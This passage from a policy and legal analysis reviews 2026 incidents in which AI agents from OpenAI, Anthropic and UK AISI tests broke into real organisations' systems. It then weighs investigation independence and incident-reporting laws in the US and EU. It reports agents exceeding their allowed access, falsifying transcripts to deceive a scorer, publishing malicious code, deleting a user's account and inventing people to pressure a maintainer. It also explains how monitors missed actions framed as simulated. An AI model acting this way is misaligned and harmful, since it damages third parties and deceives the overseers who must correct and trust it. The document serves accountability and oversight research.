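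In court, a party that relies on a transcript normally has to show that it is authentic, and the other side could cite the 7 per cent figure to dispute the authenticity of every transcript. A judge would probably still admit transcripts that matched independent logs, but an isolated passage about what an agent intended would be easier to challenge.

### Was the investigation independent?

Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, argued that OpenAI's terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. He compared working under them to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage, with only days to read the evidence (Fortune, 2026). According to Kahn, he also said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited an investigation this way. Kahn concludes that a regulator needs the power to make AI companies hand over evidence.

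Some readers on LessWrong were harsher. One wrote that no other industry would call the report independent, since OpenAI could redact it and could refuse to invite the investigators back. The reader praised the investigators' work but blamed OpenAI for taking credit for an independent inquiry while restricting it. They wanted developers to give outside investigators the same access and editorial freedom that the NTSB has, and wanted the law to require this if necessary.

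Another reader thought the cause lay in the agents' earlier messages, so the investigators should have withdrawn, or at least protested, when they learned that agents were already coordinating on 26 June. The objection is only partly right. The rebuild erased those messages, and agents set up a new board in July without them. But agents may have learned in training to look for such a channel, and the investigators' terms did not cover that possibility.

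Wijk and colleagues disclosed most of these limits. They defended the arrangement, arguing that outsiders should come in early, and said OpenAI had answered their questions frankly and shared more data when asked. They called the exercise "an excellent precedent". METR depends on good working relationships with developers, and the three researchers had acknowledged weighing the risk of discouraging future invitations.

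The result supports their case up to a point. The report contains much that embarrasses OpenAI, including the agents' tampering and their willingness to continue after recognising that the attack was wrong. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found it far more revealing than OpenAI's own report, which he criticised for its lack of reflection on the company's decisions and safety culture. OpenAI evidently did not use its redaction rights to hide the worst of the agents' behaviour.

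The critics have a stronger argument about scope. However honest the investigators were, they could not report on decisions they had no permission to examine. They therefore could not fill the gap that Mowshowitz complained about in OpenAI's report, so his complaint applies to the whole public record.

Later discoveries made the gap look more important. In September, US senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI that researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, which agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had used to communicate for weeks. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had learned of this by June and taken steps to cut off access. If so, this is further evidence that the company could have foreseen the July attack. Fortune reports that OpenAI apparently chose not to disclose the episode.

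Blumenthal asked OpenAI whether it had denied the investigators any information, why it had limited the dates, and whether it had given them data about the German website. He also asked when the board's safety committee had learned of the breaches, which is similar to a question Boeing's shareholders raised about that company's board. He argued that audits should be mandatory.

Mandatory audits would also give the investigators much less reason to worry about future invitations, because developers could not refuse. Investigators would still need some cooperation. In this case they relied on OpenAI's staff to explain the data and on its computers to process it, and a company that resented the investigation could make both much slower.

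Legal access to the records would not help if they became harder to understand. Blumenthal notes in his letter that OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra, which it released a week after the two reports, as "less monitorable" than its predecessors. Safety researchers warned that technical changes affecting the model's chain of thought could make a similar investigation more difficult. Wijk and colleagues were able to establish why the agents attacked Hugging Face largely because the agents had explained their reasons in English.

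## Incidents at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began searching its test records for similar incidents. It found that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests, and that the organisations had not noticed. On 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, discovered that agents in one of its tests had been targeting real people and organisations on the internet.

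### What Anthropic found

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents involving six runs. Four of the six runs attacked the same organisation.

Those figures are now out of date. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, staff found a batch that the first search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 September, after searching about 481 million transcripts from testing and training. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity, though there may have been less severe ones.

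Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. This rate is weak evidence of how the models behave when they can reach the internet, because Anthropic did not report how many of the runs had a working connection.

In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a flag.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (one run) | Accidentally made its target unreachable, tried eight times to give up, then broke into an outside organisation's machine | Almost always assumed that the machine belonged to the exercise |
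| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one and copied user data; in one run it also deleted a user's account | Recognised that the company was real and continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used a leaked login to enter a security company's database | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided it was simulated |
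| Internal research model (one run) | Lost its target when the test shut it down, then broke into an unrelated organisation's system | Decided that the internet was a replica, but later recognised a real company and stopped |

### The open connection

Irregular, a company that tests models for several AI developers, built all four test environments. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the environments were connected to the internet. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company noticed the error. Anthropic also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag.

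The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Mythos 5 reached the internet around its 30th action and published the malicious package around its 1,400th, so anyone watching live would have had ample time to stop it. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the runs live, checking every route to the internet beforehand, or reading the logs more closely might have prevented the incidents.

### Did the models believe the instruction?

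In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the training meant to make a model behave as its developer intends. In their reasoning, the models had called the internet a simulation, and Anthropic largely accepted that they believed this. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

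Researchers restarted the models from various points in the transcripts, sometimes after editing what the models had seen. They also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from its run separately. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the evidence came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1 per cent of its actions.

Stronger evidence that the target was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than what it did. When researchers added signs of a real internet just before the model committed to publishing the package, the share of reruns in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it carried on about as often as before. It gave up that route only when researchers inserted an unambiguous statement that the target was live on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked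 for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, already accepted that the company was real, so further proof made almost no difference. Its behaviour depended instead on whether it had permission. It acted against the company in about 69 per cent of unedited reruns, but in only 23 per cent when the company's system displayed a notice forbidding access, and in none when the user forbade it.

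The false statement about the internet therefore excuses only some of the behaviour. It is a good excuse for a model that honestly believes it, a weaker one for a model that has seen evidence against it, and no excuse for a model that realises the internet is real and continues because nobody has told it to stop. The research model came closest to an honest mistake, since it spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, although it gave too little weight to the evidence that it was. Mythos 5 ran no systematic tests, and Opus 4.7 knew the internet was real.

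The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* overlooks these differences when it says of the false instruction that "the model believed it".

### Developer, contractor and model

If the model made a reasonable mistake, the cause lies with whoever gave it false information and an open connection. If it disregarded good evidence that the information was false, an inquiry also has to examine the conduct of the people who trained it.

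The false instruction makes Anthropic's position worse because it weakened another safeguard besides the one the open connection removed. A model that treats its surroundings as unreal has less reason to be careful. Anthropic could have tested the claim before making it, but trying to reach a website from the model's own machine would not have been enough, because the research model got out through the machines it was supposed to attack. The published evidence suggests carelessness rather than recklessness, because nobody at Anthropic is known to have realised that the connection was open.

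Anthropic's later experiments cast doubt on its suggestion in July that clearer limits in the instructions would probably have kept the models off the internet. Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time when a reminder of the limits was the last thing it had read, but only 40 per cent of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. A single warning at the start of a day-long run might therefore have had little effect.

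Giving models a way to abandon a task looks more promising. When researchers told the research model that it could abandon a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of finding its target gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's harness. Anthropic is responsible for that fault regardless of what Irregular did.

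It is harder to judge whether Anthropic was negligent in how it trained Mythos 5. The company had made two versions, one of which was trained on tasks that rewarded it for accepting legitimate obstacles. It released the other, which its employees found much more usable. The released version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake, but a court would have to judge the decision on what the company knew at the time, when it had only weak evidence that leaving them out made the model less aligned.

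Foreseeability would be easier to argue, because Anthropic had already reported milder examples of reckless behaviour and biased reasoning in earlier models. Anthropic cites these examples to stress that the incidents did not reveal a new kind of misalignment, but a claimant could use them to show that it had been warned.

Irregular's share of responsibility is the least clear. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. Irregular replied that the problem was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and that no issues remained open. It later promised a white paper, according to Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*.

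Several developers had therefore relied on the same contractor to contain their agents, so a single weakness could affect them all. The published accounts do not establish whether Irregular had promised to isolate the environments or Anthropic was supposed to request this. The contract and the messages between the two companies' engineers would probably settle the question.

Even a clear breach by Irregular would not absolve Anthropic. American courts usually do not hold a client liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, but they make exceptions for especially dangerous work, and a client is always responsible for its own carelessness. Anthropic chose the models, switched off their usual safeguards, wrote the false instruction and held the transcripts. It says it is approaching the repairs as if it were solely responsible, which is sensible for a safety investigation but is not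 an admission of legal fault. Anthropic has since set requirements that contractors must meet before they test unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards.

### The UK institute investigates itself

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). It had given its agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cybersecurity classifiers. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour.

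AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, then invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but admitted that it was narrowly avoided in several cases.

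Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The remaining nine runs must therefore have been Mythos 5 runs, or about 21 per cent of the 43 in which AISI used it. GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in 1 of its 35 runs, and the five other models took none in 44 runs. The nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent, because most of the actions belonged to one connected line of activity and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

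The result still helps to interpret Anthropic's case. AISI had not cut off internet access or claimed to, yet the same model misbehaved, so a false statement about internet access cannot be the whole explanation. A seemingly impossible task cannot be the whole explanation either. AISI had mistakenly given some agents instructions that made the challenge appear unsolvable within the rules, but others misbehaved even though they had everything they needed. AISI could not tell to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional test.

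AISI acknowledged several faults of its own. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It had no live monitoring designed for the test. It also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

The accounts appear to conflict over whether the test instructions explicitly prohibited what the agents did on the internet. OpenAI said that its model had used the internet in ways the instructions prohibited, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*. But AISI's technical report, quoted by the legal news service Out-Law, says the agents had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet". The instructions may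 have differed between runs. If an agent broke an explicit rule, it has a training problem that clearer instructions may not fix.

An outside investigator might have reached the same conclusions about AISI, but the institute was badly placed to judge itself "a capable organisation with strong safety practices", as it did in the report. The NTSB's independence is meant to avoid this problem.

### Finding an incident in one's own logs

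Hugging Face shut out its attackers within about two days of the first break-in. Anthropic took about three months to find its April incidents and seven to find the January one, and it began looking only because of OpenAI's disclosure. After that long, a victim may no longer have its own logs of the incident.

A victim who discovers an attack can make it public without waiting for the developer but, like Hugging Face, may not know who was responsible or why. Anthropic, by contrast, had transcripts showing which model had acted and what it had tried to do, including the deletion of a user's account, but needed the victims' help to establish the full damage. The attacks might never have come to light without a review of Anthropic's logs. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, and although the software registry's security system removed Mythos 5's package within an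 hour, nobody traced it to the company.

Reviewing logs at this scale also means relying on AI to read them. When Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the reasoning was hidden, it flagged about 50 per cent. Investigators should therefore have the actions reviewed separately from the agent's explanation of them. Anthropic's first scan also missed an incident, so a clean result from a first search deserves caution. This applies to METR (2026), which reported on 31 August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

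The disclosures are unlikely to have been a stunt to advertise the models' power, although Out-Law reports that some commentators suspected this. AISI sells no models, and Anthropic's models had mostly exploited weak passwords and other elementary mistakes. Admissions that embarrass the organisation making them are usually credible, and Anthropic's account of its training decision is a good example.

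Anthropic's favourable interpretations deserve less trust. Its two main reassurances in July were that the models had thought the targets were simulated and that the newest model had stopped when it realised they were real. In September the company abandoned much of the first. It also reran the newest model from the point where it had stopped, and the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing results that undermined its own account. But for six weeks outsiders could do little to correct that account, and the Mythos 5 transcript is the only one the company has said it is releasing. Neither disclosure includes much about which managers approved the testing arrangements or whether anyone had questioned them.

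### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in September that METR would investigate all four incidents. Under the agreement, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may give it confidential information. The two can extend the initial eight-week term, and Anthropic said it intended to allow as much time as METR considered necessary. These terms are much broader than those OpenAI had offered for the Hugging Face inquiry, which had six days of visits and fixed dates. They could let METR examine the training decision and Anthropic's dealings with Irregular.

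METR does not appear to have published its findings by 6 December 2026. Eight weeks from the announcement would have ended in early November.

In its summary of the terms, Anthropic does not say whether it can redact the report, and its use of redaction has varied in other reviews. It had the right to veto METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based only on an internal document, but it removed nothing. In October it began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The following month it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic said the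 redacted material could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence.

Information about a past break-in should be less useful to competitors, so Anthropic would have a weaker reason to redact it. AISI planned a review by METR as well, but in August the two organizations were still deciding its scope.

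## Reporting laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

California already had a law on reporting AI incidents when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but state officials concluded that it did not require OpenAI to report the attack. The law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), took effect on 1 January 2026. Two similar laws, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, take effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025.

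### What the four laws require

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. SB 53 follows the principle of "trust but verify" from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies design their own methods of managing risk and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check the companies' claims. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

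SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but only a large one can be fined for failing to, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). New York uses the same thresholds. The EU's computing threshold is lower. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers of such models can meet their duties under the Act.

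| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident, defined as in California | Critical safety incident, in a law modelled on California's | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one occurred | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one occurred | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
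| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general | The EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Account of causes | None beyond a short description | None beyond a short description, but the office can add requirements | Depends on the reporting system the agency sets up | Chain of events and root cause analysis under the Code |
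| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests | The state's summary must omit trade secrets | Authorities must protect trade secrets |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
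| Power to investigate | None in the law itself | None specific to incidents | Annual outside audits from 2028 | The AI Office can demand documents and test models |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours and require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

The state penalties are small for these companies, since $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a developer that only just qualifies as large. A California Legislature analysis of SB 53 records that amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. It also records that they narrowed some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause harm, a change that mattered in July 2026.

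### Was the attack a critical safety incident?

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the first three depend on harm.

1. **Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.** The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a person who has them can run the model. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so this clause did not apply whatever the agents took.
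2. **A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.** The agents' conduct fits part of the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, which covers cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision and models that evade their developer's control. But the risk must be one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A lawyer could argue that any harm from such a risk is enough. The more natural reading is that a risk of catastrophe materialises when the catastrophe happens.
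3. **A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.** OpenAI had arguably lost control of its agents, but again there was no injury, and damage to property does not count.

The fourth clause covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, even if no harm results. The deception must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

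Agents tried to deceive the automated scorer by falsifying entries in some of their transcripts. OpenAI could say that they were cheating on a test, not subverting its monitoring, but the agents expected the scorer to check for cheating, which makes it at least similar to a monitor. Their escape through Artifactory is a weaker example of deception, because exploiting a software flaw does not necessarily deceive anyone.

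The exception for evaluations would probably not have helped OpenAI, because it covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deception itself, and ExploitGym was designed to make agents attack particular programs. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exception when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

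The hardest requirement to meet is the increase in catastrophic risk. The falsified entries were small and easy to recognise, which suggests they posed little danger by themselves. But they came from agents that had taken over another company's servers, and OpenAI called the incident a warning shot. The law does not specify how much the risk must increase or who decides. In practice the developer decides first, because it has the transcripts.

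OpenAI therefore had a defensible reason not to report the attack, but its position was weaker than the public discussion suggested. KQED's account of the law leaves out the deception clause, as does the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for legislators, which mentions only death, bodily injury and damage above $1 billion. METR's *Frontier AI regulations* does include deception among the incidents that developers must report within 15 days.

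The 15-day deadline would also have been difficult to apply, because it runs from when the developer discovers the critical safety incident. Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, the report would have been due on 4 August. But the outside researchers didn't find the falsified transcripts until their third visit, in August. If a developer doesn't look for deception, the 15 days may never begin.

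### What officials said

At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The public did not learn about the falsified transcripts until 16 days later, when OpenAI and the outside researchers published their reports. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident.

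Snow's testimony concerned whether OpenAI had to file a report, so it does not establish whether OpenAI filed one anyway. Any report would be exempt from public records requests. KQED reports that a company spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but the statement did not name them.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The following month a watchdog group, the Midas Project, said that OpenAI might have broken the law by releasing new models without publishing risk assessments it had promised (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the framework must cover the risk that models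 used inside the company will get around the company's oversight. The attorney general could therefore seek a penalty for a broken promise about internal testing even if no critical safety incident had occurred.

Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. OpenAI's leaders had opposed that bill, but in August the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Newsom's office replied to critics that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". That is only partly true of incident reporting, because the law requires the Department of Technology to recommend annual updates to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not to the definition of a critical safety incident. Legislators would have to change that definition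 without a required recommendation.

New York's new law would not have settled the matter, because the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) repeats California's four clauses almost word for word. The shorter deadline in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) does not apply to events outside the definition. For events that it covers, a developer must report once it knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so it cannot wait until it has finished its inquiry.

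### Was it a serious incident in Europe?

Article 3 of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm.

| Harm | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Death or serious harm to someone's health | None reported |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Unlikely, since Hugging Face shut the agents out within about two days |
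| A breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | Possible if the agents unlawfully read personal data, but the only customer content they are known to have accessed was five datasets apparently related to hacking tests |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | Arguable, depending on whether stolen code and the cost of repairing the servers count as serious harm to property |

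The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, strengthens the case for a report. It sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach involving a developer's model, a category that includes cyberattacks. Agents with administrator-level access to several groups of another company's servers had plainly caused such a breach. Counting from 20 July, OpenAI's first report would have been due by 25 July.

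OpenAI could respond that the Code's deadlines apply only to events that already meet the Act's definition, which would bring the dispute back to harm to property. It could also point out that the Act excludes research and testing on models not yet on the market. But some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, so the exclusion is at best a partial answer.

It is unclear whether OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office or whether the Office has taken any formal step over it. The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, two weeks after the attack came to light. It can now request information from a developer without announcing the request.

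The Code also requires much more than the state laws do. A developer must describe the chain of events, the harm, and what it has done or plans to do in response, and provide whatever root cause analysis it has. It must update its report at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and submit a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. This resembles the nuclear industry's practice of requiring early notice and a later explanation.

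### Reporting and investigating

A duty to report obliges a developer to tell an authority that an incident happened. If the authority also has the power to investigate, it can find out what the developer left out by demanding records, questioning staff or examining the system. Without that power, it has to rely on the facts the developer chooses to report. Investigators could disprove the letters from Davis-Besse only because they could get the plant's videotape.

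California's reporting form covers the date, the reason the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The developer may amend its report when it learns more but does not have to. The Office of Emergency Services must review the report and can pass it to other authorities. SB 53 does not let the office subpoena documents, enter premises or run the model. If OpenAI had filed a report in July, a few accurate sentences about agents escaping from a test might have satisfied the law without mentioning the alerts in June or the decision to restart.

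California has a stronger investigative power outside SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of OpenAI and then served it with an investigative subpoena, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He relied on general powers of his office, which do not depend on whether SB 53 required a report. He could also use them to investigate the management decisions that Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to examine. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that he sued in November, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the attack. But the investigation concerned liability, and Bonta opened it only after OpenAI had made the incident public. He could not have subpoenaed records of an incident he did not know about.

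New York's law is more flexible. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the new office write rules requiring further information after a critical safety incident. These rules could require an account of causes, though only for incidents within the narrow definition. Large developers must also register and pay a share of the office's costs, so the office should have money to hire people who can understand the reports. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement team in November.

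The AI Act is the only one of the four laws that both requires reporting and itself grants broad investigative powers. The AI Office can demand documents and information, and fine a developer that gives incomplete or misleading answers. If the documents are not enough, it can evaluate the model, appoint independent experts to help, and request access to the source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. An unreleased research model would again be the difficult case, because its developer may dispute whether the Act covers it.

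### Employees as a source of evidence

Whistleblowers can tell an authority about an incident that the company has misclassified or concealed. SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company who has the power to deal with the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

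If the company retaliates, the employee can sue and recover legal fees. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This demanding standard matters because employers can usually find some other reason for a dismissal.

Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous disclosures. They must give the employee who made a disclosure monthly updates on the investigation, and share disclosures at least quarterly with officers and directors, except those the disclosure accuses. An investigator could later use these records to establish what the company's leaders knew. If someone had used the channel to report the message board in May, OpenAI's directors could have received the warning before the attack, although with quarterly sharing it might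 also have reached them too late.

The 2026 incidents show gaps in SB 53's new whistleblower protections. The California Legislature removed contractors from the bill, so an engineer at Irregular, the firm that built Anthropic's faulty test environments, would not be covered. An on-call technician who investigates network alerts might not be covered either, because the technician might not count as responsible for critical safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a suspected violation, but it is less useful when the event that worries them may have been legal. SB 53's new protections also do not cover disclosures to the press.

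Illinois also requires whistleblower protections, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. New York dropped both whistleblower protections and outside audits from the final RAISE Act, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports. The EU's general whistleblower protection directive covers breaches of the AI Act.

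### Illinois's audits

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. The developer must keep the report for as long as the model exists and for five years afterwards, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). An investigator could therefore still obtain it long after an incident.

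Law firms disagree about how much of the report the public will see. Skadden reads the bill as requiring the developer to publish a redacted copy with a summary within 30 days and send the report to the state. Crowell & Moring says only that the developer must publish a "high-level summary" and give the state the report on request. The bill's sponsor expects developers to publish redacted reports, which supports Skadden's reading.

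An audit could expose a weakness before anything goes wrong. An auditor who visited OpenAI in June 2026 might have asked what happened after staff found agents on the message board, and whether anyone could restart a test without finding out. But the auditor mainly compares the company's conduct with the law and with the company's own promises, so a developer with a vague framework will pass more easily. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do with financial auditors, which gives an auditor who hopes to be rehired some reason to be lenient. Illinois's ban on financial interests does not remove that incentive.

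Audits are also too infrequent to replace incident investigations. Agents went from their first internet access after the restart to administrator-level control of Hugging Face servers in under five days. An annual audit could find missing controls before such an attack or review the response afterward, but someone else would have to secure the evidence between audits.

### Objections to reporting

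Officials worry that a broad definition would bring them too many reports of minor events. Judging by figures from 2026, that seems to depend on which events companies must report. Anthropic searched its own transcripts and found 9.2 million with signs of internet access, but only four incidents involving break-ins. Requiring reports of every unexpected connection would be useless, but if the duty covered unauthorised access to someone else's systems, Anthropic would have had to file four reports. The Hugging Face attack would also have qualified, without any argument about deception. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a federal bill that would go further and cover loss of control even when it causes no harm.

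Developers also fear losing trade secrets, since a useful account of an incident may describe unreleased models or training methods. To protect these secrets, California and New York exempt incident reports from public records requests, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois's summary may not compromise trade secrets or cybersecurity. California will publish anonymised, combined information each year from 2027, and New York from 2028, but other developers may learn little from it. There are so few frontier developers that a summary detailed enough to help others fix a similar weakness could also identify the company involved.

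Confidential sharing between authorities is a partial solution. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel between states. KQED, however, raises the concern that nobody knows how often models have escaped at companies that chose not to disclose it, whereas California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches. The public may therefore be more likely to hear about an incident from the victim of an AI agent than from the company that was running it.

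Self-incrimination is a bigger problem in practice than in law. In the United States, the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination protects individuals, not corporations, so a developer cannot use it to refuse to report. But the developer may still write as little as possible. In Illinois, the report goes directly to the attorney general, who enforces the law. California and New York keep reports from the public, but neither state's law bars their use in a lawsuit. Federal law does bar the use of NTSB accident reports in damages suits. Legislators could encourage candour by giving developers' reports the same protection while leaving the underlying logs and messages available to claimants. This would do less for an engineer who fears personal blame. Denmark's ban on using aviation reports against the people who filed them is a closer model for protecting engineers.

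The reporting deadlines are inconvenient but compatible, which partly answers the last objection, that developers will face conflicting rules. If a developer discovers a reportable cyberattack at noon on 1 March 2027, its reports to New York and Illinois are due by noon on 4 March, its first report to the EU by 6 March under the Code, and its report to California by 16 March. A developer that meets the shortest deadline can meet them all. Because the state definitions are similar, one set of facts will usually serve for all three states. Different rules on what to include could become a bigger burden, especially if New York uses its power to ask for more.

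California and New York can accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule in place of their own, and Illinois must designate any federal requirements that qualify. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local after the attacks that they did not regret doing so, and Khanna said it was better to regulate AI at the federal level. In 2026 there was no comprehensive federal AI law for the states to defer to, though a single national rule would be simpler.

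## The lawsuits against OpenAI and how negligence would be proved

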